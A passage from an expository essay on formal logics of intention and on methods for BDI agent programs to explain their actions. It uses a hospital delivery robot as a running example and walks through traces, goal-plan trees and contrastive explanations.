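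The condition on e deals with an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A man is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and the thought of it agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and runs over and kills a pedestrian, who happens to be his uncle. He had a plan for killing his uncle, but losing control of the car was not one of the ways he had left open. So he didn't do what he intended, even though his uncle died.

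### Intended delivery, foreseen noise

An agent that intends something shouldn't automatically intend everything it expects to follow. Logicians call the difficulty of ensuring this the side-effect problem. Suppose a robot intends to make a delivery and expects that doing so will wake a patient. It has chosen a timeline that includes both events, so its choice alone doesn't distinguish the intended delivery from the expected waking. Cohen and Levesque distinguish them by whether the robot is committed to bringing each one about.

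Suppose that at five past two, on its way to the back corridor, the robot receives a message that the patients there have moved to another ward. It no longer expects to wake anyone, so waking someone is no longer part of what it chooses. It has dropped this without believing that a patient has woken or that no patient ever will, and it continues with the delivery. Waking a patient was therefore never a persistent goal, so the robot did not intend it. Similarly, an everyday test of whether people intend something is whether they would try again if it failed to happen.

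However, the result depends on the message, and there was no message in the original incident. At two o'clock the robot believed that nobody had woken yet, had chosen a future in which somebody would, and kept to that choice until it heard the patient wake. This meets every condition for a persistent goal. The robot also expected its own driving to wake the patient, so the extra conditions for an intention can be met as well.

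*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) states the objection in general terms. On Cohen and Levesque's definitions, an agent avoids intending a side effect only if it later stops believing that the side effect will follow. There are exceptions, so *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, 2005), a master's thesis on the logic, lists the step from intended result to side effect as invalid even for an agent that never stops believing in the link. For instance, waking a patient can't be an achievement goal if the patient is already awake. But this exception doesn't cover a patient who was asleep.

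The flaw could mislead an investigator. If they applied the definition to the incident, they would conclude that the robot was committed to waking the patient. On a night when the message came at five past two, they would conclude that the robot had not been committed at two o'clock, even though it was running the same program and was in the same state. What an agent intends at a given moment shouldn't depend on what someone tells it five minutes later.

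### Believing everything that follows

In possible-worlds logics, an agent believes every logical truth and everything that follows from its beliefs, a property called *logical omniscience*. This happens because the agent believes whatever is true in every timeline it thinks possible, and if some statements are true in all of those timelines, so are their logical consequences.

Suppose the robot's beliefs include a floor plan, a list of occupied beds, the loudness of its wheels, and a rule for how sound carries through doors. Together, these may imply that the patient in bed 7 will wake. If so, the robot counts as believing this under the logic, even if its program never calculated it. An investigator given an explanation based on the logic would be told that the robot knew it would wake someone and went ahead, when in fact its designers had never made it check. Different people may be answerable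 for these two faults.

Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that their own logic has the same problem and that a weaker semantics would partly solve it, but they keep the traditional one. Creel built a small working agent based on the Cohen and Levesque logic and limited its inferences by attaching a cost to each fact, a solution Creel calls crude. A real program has to stop making inferences at some point, so an accurate explanation should report only what the program had inferred by then.

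### Three objections from Singh, and a repair

In 1992 the computer scientist Munindar Singh published a critique of the Cohen and Levesque logic, which Creel describes in detail. Among other things, Singh criticized a theorem about success. Suppose an agent has a persistent goal, is always right when it believes the goal has come about, and never comes to believe the goal impossible before dropping it. Cohen and Levesque prove that the goal will eventually come about. The proof relies on their assumption that no agent pursues a goal for ever. The agent must therefore drop the goal at some point, and it can do so only when it believes the goal achieved or impossible. Since the agent doesn't believe the goal impossible, it must believe the goal achieved, and by assumption that belief is correct.

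This proof doesn't require the agent to do anything. Singh's example is the goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. If Singh had this goal and never believed it impossible, the theorem would imply that Kohl eventually gets there, even if neither of them tried. It would also imply that the medicine arrives while the hospital robot sits on its charger. If the robot used this theorem to answer a nurse's question, it could promise a delivery that it had no plan to make.

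Singh also shows that, in this logic, an agent cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. An intention to act is a persistent goal of having done the action, and a persistent goal requires the agent to believe that the goal is not yet met. Immediately after the robot sounds its chime at a doorway, it believes that it has just done so, and therefore can't intend to sound it again. If someone asked why it chimed twice, an explanation based on the logic would have to call the second chime unintentional.

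The remaining objection concerns doing several things at once. Singh imagines a cafeteria worker with an order for tea and an order for coffee. The worker picks up a cup before deciding which drink to pour first. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, the worker serves coffee intentionally only if they believed at the start that the whole sequence was about to happen, from picking up the cup to bringing it to the table. The worker didn't believe this about either drink, so by this definition they serve both unintentionally. A robot carrying medicine for two patients would often be in the same position, and it could not truthfully explain much of its ordinary work by saying "I intended to".

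Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, a 2007 paper that develops Creel's thesis, repair all three faults. They distinguish a weak intention, which is a commitment without a complete plan, from a strong intention, which the agent is carrying out now. For actions, the definitions are:

```
WEAK-INTEND1(a) = for some s, P-GOAL( DONE(a ; s) )
INTEND1′(a)     = for some s, P-GOAL( DONE(a ; s) ) ∧ BEL( HAPPENS(a ; s) )
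```

Here s is an outcome that the agent expects from the action. Technically, s is a set of timelines, because the grammar of the logic doesn't allow "for some statement". The cafeteria worker can have weak intentions to serve both drinks, and forms a strong intention to serve one when deciding which to pour. To handle the Everest case, Creel and colleagues also assume that agents do not put off their commitments forever. An agent that stays committed to a result, and doesn't come to believe it impossible, must eventually form a strong intention to bring it about.

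Repeated actions become possible because each one can have a different outcome. A lumberjack swings the axe the same way each time, but each stroke should leave a deeper cut than the last. Someone who rings an alarm twice wants the second ring to warn whoever is within earshot then. The robot's second chime could be for a visitor who has just come round the corner.

Creel and colleagues also check the new definitions against Bratman's three roles. An agent that can't procrastinate forever has to look for a plan. If the robot intends to hand over the medicine and always believes that entering the isolation ward would prevent it from ever doing so, it can't intend to enter the ward first and hand over the medicine afterwards. If an attempt fails, the robot remains committed, so it only has to decide what to do next.

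The expected outcomes are probably the most useful part of the repair for explanation, since someone who asks why the robot chimed wants to know what the chime was for. But the definition requires only that some outcome exist, so a robot would still have to record which one.

The repair also has drawbacks. A weak intention can succeed by accident, so Chisholm's driver fulfils his weak intention to kill his uncle. A strong intention requires the agent to believe that its plan will work, so a robot that suspects a door may be locked can't strongly intend to deliver the medicine through it. Creel and colleagues admit that logical omniscience and part of the side-effect problem remain.

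Herzig and Lorini also object that Cohen and Levesque's definition doesn't require the agent's action to cause the result. Someone who eats breakfast just before sunrise could count as intending the sun to rise. They propose also requiring the agent to believe that the result won't happen without the action. This excludes the sunrise but not the patient's waking, since the robot may well believe that the patient would otherwise sleep until morning.

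### Intention as a basic attitude

Rao and Georgeff treat intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and goals, with its own set of possible worlds, rather than defining it in terms of choice. Each world is a tree with one past and many possible futures. A branching point represents a choice open to the agent, so the robot's choice between the back corridor and waiting is a fork within a tree. Multiple trees represent its uncertainty about whether a door is locked. A result is *optional* if it happens on at least one branch and *inevitable* if it happens on all of them.

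The logic also distinguishes succeeding at an action, failing at it, and not attempting it. Rao and Georgeff give the example of a thief who robs a bank, one who tries and fails, and one who never tries. An agent that intends a single basic action will attempt it but may not succeed. The robot can therefore report that it intended to open a door that turned out to be locked.

Rao and Georgeff replace realism with *strong realism* to handle side effects. Every tree the agent believes possible must have a corresponding goal tree, made by cutting away some of its branches. Every goal tree must in turn have an intention tree, made by cutting away more. Some goal trees may also match no tree the agent believes possible, and some intention trees may match no goal tree.

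Their example is a patient who believes that having a tooth filled always hurts. The patient intends the filling but needn't intend the pain, however firm that belief is, because an agent intends only what is true in all its intention trees, and one of them may contain a painless filling. The patient can still act on the belief, for instance by taking a painkiller along. Likewise, the robot can intend the delivery without intending to wake anyone, and can slow down because of its belief about the noise.

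This answers the objection to Cohen and Levesque, but it shows only that the robot need not have intended the waking. Whether it did depends on whether its intention trees include a quiet delivery, and somebody has to say what in the program corresponds to a tree. Creel notes that possible-worlds semantics has no grounding in the architecture of actual systems, so an investigator couldn't find the trees by inspecting the robot.

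In this logic, an agent still intends whatever follows logically from its intentions, and it intends every logical truth. The robot's intentions therefore depend on how the engineer encodes the link between the back corridor and the noise. The robot can intend the route without the noise if the link is one of its beliefs, but it intends the noise as well if the engineer makes noise part of the definition of "taking the back corridor at night".

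Because intention is a separate attitude, Rao and Georgeff can also compare rules for when to give one up. They describe three strategies.

| Strategy | The robot keeps its intention to deliver until | If it believes every route is closed | If the delivery is still possible but no longer a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes the medicine has arrived | It keeps the intention | It keeps the intention |
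| Single-minded | it believes the medicine has arrived, or no longer believes that delivery is possible | It may give up | It keeps the intention |
| Open-minded | it believes the medicine has arrived, or delivery is no longer one of its goals | It may give up, since an agent must believe its goals are achievable | It may give up |

In symbols, the single-minded strategy is:

```
INTEND(inevitable eventually p) →
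  inevitable( INTEND(inevitable eventually p)
              UNTIL ( BEL(p) ∨ ¬BEL(optional eventually p) ) )
```

An agent can mix strategies, and Rao and Georgeff are particularly interested in one that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. A robot like this could abandon the delivery when the doctor cancelled it, but until then it would keep to the back corridor for as long as it believed that route would work. This would explain why a robot that had already turned round didn't go back when the porters cleared the main corridor. The hospital might reasonably object to this strategy, but staff could identify it as the reason for the robot's behaviour.

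Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that it has succeeded. They concede that this holds whether or not the agent acts intentionally, much the same weakness that Singh found in Cohen and Levesque's theorem. They therefore add a theorem about a single-minded agent that performs only actions it intends and doesn't lose its relevant beliefs while performing them. They think it reasonable to expect this of an agent in a world without surprises, but a robot in a hospital corridor will encounter surprises.

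### Listing intentions one by one

In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent intends whatever is true in all its intention trees, so it also intends every logical consequence of its intentions. Cohen and Levesque's logic avoids this for intention, but not for belief and choice, from which it builds intention. In *A Representationalist Theory of Intention*, Konolige and Pollack (1993) argued that normal modal logics, whose operators have this property, were the wrong tool for intention, and that representing the agent's cognitive state directly would be simpler.

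A more recent alternative is neighbourhood semantics, which gives the agent a list of the propositions it intends. Intending one proposition doesn't automatically add its consequences to the list. Cao (2025), in *A Complete Mental Temporal Logic for Intelligent Agents*, uses this method in a logic called BPICTL, which adds belief, preference and intention to a standard logic of branching time. One of its axioms is:

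```
INTEND(p) → PREFER(p) ∧ BEL(¬p) ∧ BEL(optional eventually p)
```

So an agent that intends the delivery prefers it, believes it hasn't happened yet, and believes it can still happen. Another axiom extends an intention from one statement to another only if the agent believes the two are equivalent. Believing that the delivery will wake a patient doesn't seem to be enough to make the agent intend the waking, since the patient might wake without the delivery succeeding, as in timeline C. The agent still believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, so logical omniscience remains. Cao proves that the logic is complete, meaning that every formula true in all its models has a proof. Cao also gives an algorithm for model checking, which automatically tests whether a formula holds in a given model.

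With these two axioms, no agent in BPICTL can intend anything. Suppose the robot intends the delivery. It then believes that the delivery hasn't happened and, like every agent in the logic, that contradictions are false. Two false statements have the same truth value, so the robot believes that "the patient has the medicine" is equivalent to a contradiction. It must therefore intend the contradiction and believe that the contradiction can come true, which the axioms for belief forbid.

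The completeness proof doesn't reveal the problem, because the axioms are consistent as long as no agent has intentions, and the agent in Cao's sample model has none. An obvious repair is to carry intentions over only between statements that the agent believes will always have the same truth value, now and in the future. The robot believes that the delivery can happen and that a contradiction can't be true, so the argument would fail. Intentions also wouldn't carry over between the delivery and the waking, because of timeline C.

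### Intentions with dates

All of these logics specify that an agent will do something eventually, or until some condition holds, but none specifies when, which a nurse often wants to know. In 2009, the computer scientist Yoav Shoham proposed treating intentions as entries in a database. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) develops this idea into a logic.

They introduce it with a story about a household robot called Bobby. The original version drops each task as soon as someone gives it another. After an update, it leaves everything until the last moment, and an open bridge delays it so that it reaches the shop minutes after closing time. Another update lets it schedule tasks but not reschedule them. When someone tells it at noon to clean the house, which takes three hours, it misses its two o'clock shopping trip, so there is no dinner.

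In the database view, a separate planner decides what to do, and the database keeps the resulting commitments consistent with each other and with the robot's beliefs. Each intention pairs an action with a time. The hospital robot's database might contain "enter the back corridor, 02:10" and "hand over the medicine, 02:15".

van Zee and colleagues separate strong beliefs, which don't depend on the robot's plans, from weak beliefs, which do. If the robot intends an action, it weakly believes that the action's effects will follow, and can plan on that basis. The conditions an action needs are treated more leniently. The robot may intend to hand over the medicine at 02:15 without knowing whether a nurse will be there to receive it, provided it doesn't believe that nobody will be. The whole database is coherent if the robot weakly believes that it can carry out all its intended actions together.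 Bobby, for example, can afford food or cleaning equipment but not both, so it would normally be incoherent for Bobby to intend to buy both.

Beliefs and intentions then change together. If the robot learns that there will be no nurse at 02:15, it has to drop the handover, along with its weak belief that the patient will have the medicine by 02:16 and any later plans that relied on that belief. Van Zee and colleagues give general rules for such revisions and prove how the rules relate to rankings of possible models. This gives the robot a good basis for answering "why did you drop that job?", because it can point to the new belief that made its plans incoherent. However, the logic assumes that the effect of every action is certain, which isn't true of much that a robot does.

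The database lists the robot's intentions as actions with times, without their purposes. Waking a patient isn't such an action, so it is never listed as an intention. It is only a weak belief about what will happen when the robot drives past the wards. But "the patient has the medicine" is also only a weak belief, about what will happen when the robot hands the medicine over. Nothing in the list marks the delivery as the aim and the waking as a side effect, so an investigator would have to get that information from the planner.

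van Zee and colleagues discuss a further complication. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and cleaning equipment at time 2, and the only way it could pay for both is to rob a bank at time 1. The database may be coherent, and it may then imply that Bobby will rob the bank, even though Bobby would do anything to avoid it and no one ever entered the robbery as an intention. If the hospital robot took on two urgent deliveries that it could complete only by speeding past the wards, someone reading its list of intentions would see two deliveries and nothing about the speed.

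## How does a robot answer "why did you do that?"

From a dated list of intentions, like the one van Zee and colleagues propose, a nurse could learn that the hospital robot planned to enter the back corridor at 02:10, but not why. To explain why, a program needs a trace, which is a time-ordered record of what the agent program did, and the plans its programmers wrote, which connect actions to goals. Some researchers combine the two by starting from the action and working backwards through the trace. Others locate the action in a tree of goals and use its position to find the reasons for it.

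### Debuggers that answer questions

Programmers were already asking this kind of question when they debugged their code. The fault in a program often occurs long before the symptom appears, but an ordinary debugger only runs forwards. Ko and Myers built a tool called the Whyline, which lets a programmer select something a program did and ask why it happened, or ask why something else didn't. *Debugging Agent Programs with "Why?" Questions* (Winikoff, 2017) reports that the Whyline cut debugging time by a factor of eight for people programming in Alice, a teaching language. On Java programs, novices with the Whyline were about twice as fast as more experienced programmers without it.

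Hindriks (2012), in *Debugging is explaining*, proposed the same approach for agent programs, because their behaviour comes from beliefs and goals, which already serve as reasons, and from rules that a tool can inspect. Winikoff then gave exact definitions for AgentSpeak, a well-known agent language, in which an explanation for a step is an earlier point where the program could have gone another way and would then not have taken the step. There are usually many such points, so the tool reports the nearest one and lets the programmer ask again. A programmer who keeps asking eventually reaches the initial goal, and the only reason for that goal is that the programmer specified it.

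All this requires a record of what the program did. Debuggers that store a whole run of a program in an ordinary language slow it down by a factor of between 2 and 300. Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker, in *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs*, showed that agent programs can be recorded with much less slowdown. They tested four agents playing characters in a fast-moving computer game. When they saved each agent's complete state at every step, the agents completed about 90% fewer reasoning cycles per minute and produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data. When they saved only the changes to beliefs, goals and incoming events, along with the place in the source code that caused each change, the agents completed about 10% fewer cycles and produced 21 megabytes. A debugger can still reconstruct any earlier state by replaying the changes. With so little slowdown and data, a robot could record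 all the time, which matters because nobody knows in advance which night's actions will need explaining.

### The Gwendolen cycle

In 2019, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, in *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, adapted this debugging work for people who use robots rather than program them. They built their system for Gwendolen, the agent language that Fisher, Dennis and Webster use. A Gwendolen plan has a trigger, a guard and a list of steps. The guard is a condition on the program's beliefs and goals. The hospital robot's plan for the detour might look like this, in simplified notation:

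```
trigger             guard                                          steps
+blocked(main)  :   { goal delivered(medicine), open(back) }   ←   drive(back)
```

The plus sign marks a belief that the program has just acquired.

Gwendolen runs plans in a repeating cycle. Koeman and colleagues describe a simplified version with five stages, leaving out a sixth that handles messages.

1. The program selects an intention to work on. By default the intentions wait in a queue, so each gets a turn.
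2. It looks for plans that fit the intention. A plan fits if its trigger matches the event that the intention is responding to and its guard follows from the current beliefs and goals. If the intention already has steps waiting, the program simply continues with those.
3. It picks one of the plans that fit, by default the one that comes first in the program text, and puts that plan's steps on top of the intention.
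4. It carries out the top step, which may be to add a goal, add or remove a belief, or perform an action.
5. It checks the sensors. Anything new becomes an intention to add a belief, and anything the robot no longer perceives becomes an intention to remove one.

The detour takes several turns of the cycle. The camera software reports an obstacle, and the program creates an intention to believe `blocked(main)`. When that intention reaches the front of the queue, the program adds the belief. Adding a belief is an event that may need a response, so the program creates a second intention, which has no plan yet. When the second intention reaches the front, the program finds the detour plan, selects it, and starts the motors.

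The recorder stores an entry whenever the program creates, selects or modifies an intention, finds that a guard holds, generates a set of fitting plans, selects a plan, or performs an action. An invented and much shortened trace of the detour would be:

```
41   created intention 7: add belief blocked(main)             source: percept
44   created intention 8: respond to +blocked(main), no plan yet
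47   guard true: goal delivered(medicine), belief open(back)   intention 8
48   selected plan with step drive(back)                       intention 8
49   performed drive(back)                                     intention 8
```

### Working backwards through the trace

When someone presses the button, the algorithm starts from the entry they are asking about and follows a fixed rule for each kind of entry. Koeman and colleagues write the rules as a function, *why*, that refers back to itself. In words, they come to this:

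| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did you perform this action? | The program had selected a plan with this action among its steps, for the reasons it selected that plan. |
| Why did you select this plan? | The plan's guard was true, and its triggering event had occurred. |
| Why did you have this goal? | It was an initial goal, or a selected plan included adding it. |
| Why did you hold this belief? | It was an initial belief, the robot perceived something, or a selected plan included adding it. |

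If several earlier entries match a rule, the algorithm takes the most recent. For the detour, it traces the action at entry 49 back to the plan at 48, and the plan back to the guard at 47 and the triggering event at 44. So the robot drove along the back corridor because it had selected a plan containing that step. It selected the plan because it had the goal of delivering the medicine, believed the back corridor was open, and had come to believe that the main corridor was blocked.

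The algorithm could trace the explanation back to the moment someone switched the robot on, but few nurses would want that much detail. Koeman and colleagues therefore stop by default at the reason for selecting a plan or creating an intention. The user can click on part of the answer to go further back. In one of their tutorial programs, a robot lifts some rubble, and the explanation includes a link for asking why it believed it was at position (5, 5). A nurse who clicked on the blocked corridor would reach entry 41 and learn that the robot had perceived the blockage. The chain ends there because the trace doesn't extend into the camera software.

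A robot usually has several intentions at once, and the cycle switches between them, so neighbouring entries in the trace may be unrelated. Suppose the robot sounds its chime while driving past a doorway and answering a message from the pharmacy, and the plans for both include a chime. The most recently selected plan might be the one for the message, even though the chime was meant for whoever was behind the door. Koeman and colleagues avoid linking the chime to the wrong plan by giving each intention a number that it keeps as it changes, and by requiring the action and the plan to have the same number. Winikoff's 2017 version didn't need this, because it assumed that the program finishes one plan before doing anything else.

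Winikoff's explanations for programmers also mention that the earlier steps of the plan succeeded, because the program would never have reached the later step otherwise. Koeman and colleagues leave this out because they think end users wouldn't regard it as part of the reason.

The last stage turns the answer into English. For each application, someone writes a dictionary that pairs the program's terms with phrases, so that `state(X)` becomes "the robot is in state X". The system translates the programming language's symbols, such as the one for adding a goal. An error in the dictionary could make an otherwise faithful explanation misleading. Suppose the hospital robot's program adds `blocked(main)` whenever the robot's speed in the corridor falls below a threshold. If the dictionary translates this as "the main corridor is blocked", the robot will tell the nurse about an obstacle when it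 may only have been stuck behind a slow porter.

In 2019 the button was a prototype. Koeman and colleagues had tried it on tutorial programs and on a program that guides an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig. The program chooses a route based on wind speed, wind direction and risk tolerance. Its developers confirmed that the explanations would be useful to their users, who are experts in flying such aircraft and inspecting rigs. Koeman and colleagues had not run a formal evaluation, and the explanations still included some of the program's internal bookkeeping. Users could ask why the robot performed an action, held a belief or had a goal, but not why it hadn't done something else.

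### When the user expected something else

That is a large omission, because people often ask "why?" when they expected something different. The nurse may want to know why the robot didn't wait for the porters to clear the main corridor.

Winikoff's debugger already answered such questions for programmers. It finds the plan that contains the missing step and distinguishes three cases: the plan's condition was false, the program started the plan but failed before reaching the step, or an earlier plan succeeded, so the program never needed this one. If no plan for the event contains the step, the event could not have led directly to it. For the hospital this might be the most revealing answer, since it would mean that nobody had given the robot the option of waiting.

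More recently, Davies and Esfandiari's *Ex-Plan* combined a comparison of plans with a search of the trace. The user names an action and a *foil*, the alternative they had in mind. The method finds the plan that produced the action and the most similar plan that would have produced the foil, and lists the conditions that only the foil's plan requires. It then searches the trace backwards for the last event that made each condition false. In the paper's example, a household robot orders beer online instead of taking one from the fridge. Taking one requires beer in the fridge, and the trace records when the robot stopped believing there was any. In the hospital, this method would give the nurse the time when the robot concluded that the main corridor was blocked, and the investigator could check that time against the corridor's cameras.

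This method works only if something ruled the foil out. If the guard for waiting was also true, both plans were available, and the trace doesn't show why the program chose one over the other unless the designers made it record the reason. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge this limitation.

Another approach lets the user find the disagreement gradually. *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2021) describes a dialogue in which a person and the agent program take turns revealing parts of their accounts of what happened, until they find where the accounts differ or conclude that they agree. The person needn't know the right question in advance, but Davies and Esfandiari object that the person may have to ask a long series of questions before reaching the decisive one.

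### Beliefs, desires and valuings

Other methods start from the structure of the program. Maaike Harbers developed the earliest of these, which paired a hierarchy of goals with a log of behaviour and explained actions by the agent's goals and beliefs. According to Winikoff, Harbers extracted reasons using fixed patterns instead of a general algorithm.

*Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, presents a general algorithm for answering this question, based on how people explain themselves. The psychologist Bertram Malle found that people give three kinds of reason for their actions: beliefs, desires and what he calls valuings. A valuing directly expresses a positive or negative attitude to an action or its outcome, such as liking snow. A robot expresses one by saying that one option was better than another. "The main corridor was blocked" is a belief, "I wanted to deliver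 the medicine" is a desire, and "I preferred the back corridor to waiting" is a valuing.

The algorithm works on a *goal-plan tree*, which breaks a goal down into sub-goals and actions. At some nodes the agent does everything below, often in a fixed order. At others it chooses one option whose conditions hold. In the published example, a visitor to a university wants coffee. The kitchen has free but poor coffee from a machine that needs a staff card, either the visitor's own or a colleague's. A colleague, Ann, has better coffee in her office, and a shop sells very good coffee.

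```
getCoffee                                            choose one
├── getKitchenCoffee    if staffCardAvailable        do in order
│   ├── getStaffCard                                 choose one
│   │   ├── getOwnCard       if ownCard
│   │   └── getOthersCard    if colleagueAvailable
│   ├── goto(kitchen)
│   └── getCoffee(kitchen)
├── getOfficeCoffee     if AnnInOffice               do in order
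│   └── goto(office), getPod, getCoffee(office)
└── getShopCoffee       if haveMoney                 do in order
    └── goto(shop), pay(shop), getCoffee(shop)
```

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives a formal definition of the explanation for an action X. For a tree like this one, it amounts to:

```
explain(X) =
    { Desire  N        : N is a goal above X, but not a "choose one" node }
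  ∪ { Belief  pre(A)   : A is X or an earlier action, leaving out anything
                         that a preceding step was there to bring about }
  ∪ { Belief  cond(N)  : N is X or a goal above X }
  ∪ { Belief  ¬cond(M) : M is an untaken option at a choice above X,
                         and its condition was false }
  ∪ { Valuing M < N    : M is an untaken option at a choice above X,
                         its condition was true, and N was taken instead }
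```

`pre` is what must be true before an action can happen, and `cond` is the condition on an option. The definition does not count "choose one" nodes as desires because the option below them gives the listener more information. For example, the robot can say "I wanted kitchen coffee" instead of "I wanted coffee".

Suppose the agent gets its own card, goes to the kitchen and makes coffee. A colleague's card was also available and the agent had money, but Ann was out. The answer to "why did you get your own card?" then has six parts:

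- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

Unlike van Zee and colleagues' database, the tree distinguishes an aim from a consequence. If the hospital robot had a tree, delivering the medicine would be a goal above the drive along the back corridor, so the explanation would list it as a desire. Waking a patient isn't a goal above anything, so it would never be listed as a desire. It wouldn't be listed as a side effect either, unless a condition in the tree tested for it.

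The algorithm in *Why Bad Coffee?* also gives reasons that the 2026 definition leaves out. One is preparation, as when the agent goes to the kitchen because it has to be there to make the coffee. Another is the failure of an earlier attempt. If the visitor sets out for Ann's office but she has left for a meeting by the time he arrives, the explanation for going to the shop includes his failed attempt to get coffee at her office. The hospital robot would need this second kind of reason, because it set off down the main corridor and had to turn back.

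### From six reasons to two

Six reasons make a long answer to a question about fetching one staff card. Winikoff's 2026 paper shortens the answer by using the foil, the alternative action named in the question, to filter the reasons. Someone who asks "why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?" has accepted that the agent wanted kitchen coffee, since either card would have worked for that. The algorithm can therefore drop any reason that applies equally to both actions.

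In the tree, the branches for the two cards split at `getStaffCard`, the lowest node above both. The algorithm removes desires and conditions that belong to any node above both actions. It also removes reasons about choices higher in the tree than `getStaffCard`, but keeps those about the choice at `getStaffCard` itself. These rules remove four of the six reasons.

| Reason in the full answer | After "instead of a colleague's card?" |
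|---|---|
| Wanted kitchen coffee | The filter on desires removes it, because this goal is above both actions |
| A staff card was available | The filter on conditions removes it, because it is the condition on kitchen coffee, which is above both actions |
| Ann was not in her office | The filter on ruled-out options removes it, because it concerns the choice of coffee, above the parting point |
| Preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | The filter on valuings removes it, because it also concerns the choice of coffee |
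| Had its own card | Stays, as a condition of the action itself |
| Preferred its own card to a colleague's | Stays, because it concerns the choice at the parting point |

The agent can now reply that it had its own card and preferred to use it.

The contrastive answer also filters out what had to be true for earlier actions, which the full answer includes. The assumption is that people ask about the first action that surprised them. This filter has no effect here, because getting the card was the agent's first action.

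How much the filters remove depends on where the foil is in the tree. Suppose someone asks, "why did you get your own card instead of going to the shop?" These actions branch apart at the top of the tree, so they have almost nothing in common, and Winikoff's definition keeps all six reasons. One of them is Ann's absence, which is irrelevant to the choice between the kitchen and the shop.

To find out how much shorter contrastive explanations generally are, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees. Each had at least 20 nodes, at most five levels of branching and at most five branches per node, to resemble a published tree for a pancake-making robot. For every action in every tree, a program compared the full explanation with the contrastive explanation for each suitable foil. When the full explanation had up to about ten reasons, there was limited scope to shorten it. As full explanations grew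 beyond that, the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length. Contrastive explanations were also substantially shorter for two trees written for a programming competition, one for controlling lifts and one for logistics.

This is encouraging for robots with large programs, whose full explanations could be too long to read. But the test counted reasons without checking whether they were the ones a listener needed. Some answers can also be long even when the median is short, like the one about the shop. Each comparison used a single known foil, but people often don't state the foil when they ask.

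### Choosing the foil

When a question doesn't state a foil, the algorithm has to work out what the asker could have expected. A valid foil is an action that the agent didn't do but could have done instead. Testing this directly would mean exploring possible runs of the program, so Winikoff uses a condition on the tree. The two actions must lie under different options of the same choice, and each must be a possible first action of its option. The valid foils for getting one's own card are getting a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop.

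The algorithm then works out the contrastive answer for every valid foil and combines them, leaving out a reason only if none of those answers includes it. This is safe, but the combined answer can be as long as the full explanation. In the coffee example, the answer for the shop foil alone includes all six reasons.

Going to the kitchen has no valid foil under the requirement about first actions, because it is the second step in getting kitchen coffee, after getting a card. Taken literally, the definition therefore gives an empty answer to the implicit question "why did you go to the kitchen?", even though it is a natural question to ask. A working system would have to give the full explanation instead or treat the question as one about the earlier choice.

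A program that guesses a single foil can guess wrong. In one of Winikoff's test scenarios, a robot cooking a pancake flips it with a spatula once the first side is done. The contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula." That is a good answer for someone who expected the robot to toss the pancake in the air. Someone who wondered why the robot flipped it at that moment needed to hear that the first side was ready, but the filter had removed that reason because it applied equally to tossing. Winikoff suggests that this mismatch may explain why people in an experiment preferred the full explanation in this scenario.

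The same could happen in the hospital. If the nurse asks why the robot went past the wards, and the program treats the main corridor as the foil, it will reply that the main corridor was blocked. The nurse may have known that already and wanted to know why the robot didn't wait. Winikoff recommends having users state the foil, as in "why did you do X instead of F?" This requires more effort from users, and they can only name alternatives they have thought of. An interface could help by listing the options the robot had at that point, which would also let an investigator see what its designers had provided for.

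### Where the preferences come from

Both methods report conditions and preferences that a programmer wrote. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, the programmer labels each option with its quality, cost and distance, and specifies which of these matters most. The program can then explain a choice by reporting that the shop has the best coffee and that quality matters most. Someone who disagrees with the choice can see which label or priority to dispute.

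The basic version of the 2026 algorithm needs no such labels. It infers that the agent preferred the option it picked to the others available. Winikoff notes that programmers can add the labels to get more precise explanations, but without them a valuing isn't very informative. If the hospital robot's program chose between two open corridors at random, the algorithm would still report that the robot preferred the one it took. That explanation would be unfaithful, because no preference produced the choice.

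A related problem arises in Gwendolen, which by default takes the first plan in the program text that fits, so the order of the plans acts as a ranking. Winikoff's trees can represent such choices with a special node whose options the agent considers in a fixed order. For these nodes the algorithm produces no valuings and reports only the conditions that ruled out earlier options. If a programmer had put the back corridor first, perhaps without thinking about it, the explanation would be that the back corridor was open. This would be accurate, but the listener wouldn't learn that the main corridor was also open, or that the robot took the noisier route because its plan came first in the program.

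An explanation can be faithful to the program even when the program is badly designed. In an example from Winikoff's 2017 paper, a simulated robot has to find coloured blocks and deliver them in the order red, yellow, blue. It picks up a blue block, then goes to a second blue block and tries to pick that up too, which fails because it is already holding one.

The programmer asks why it tried. The debugger answers that the second block was blue, that blue was the next colour needed, and that the robot was not holding the second block. The programmer asks why the robot believed it wasn't holding the second block, and learns that this had been true since the start of the run. That seems odd, so the programmer rereads the plan's condition. It checks whether the robot is holding *that particular block*, when it should check whether the robot is holding any block. The debugger never identified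 the mistake. It gave accurate answers, and the programmer, who knew what the robot was supposed to do, noticed that one of the reasons was a poor one.

A nurse can't be expected to do the same. The programmer in the example knew the task, had the code open and understood the conditions. A missing reason is also harder to notice than a poor one. Suppose the hospital robot's programmer labelled each option with its travel time but not its noise. If the investigator asks why the robot took the back corridor instead of waiting, the robot will answer that the back corridor was faster and that speed was the most important attribute. Nothing in that answer would lead the investigator to ask about noise unless they were already thinking of the sleeping patients.

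The wording can also mislead. "I preferred the back corridor to waiting" sounds as if the robot had weighed the options itself, when a programmer, or a manager who approved the specification, set that preference months earlier. A trace that stores source-code locations could help an investigator find the line that set the preference, and then the person who wrote or approved that line.

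## What can a logic of intention show that a record cannot?

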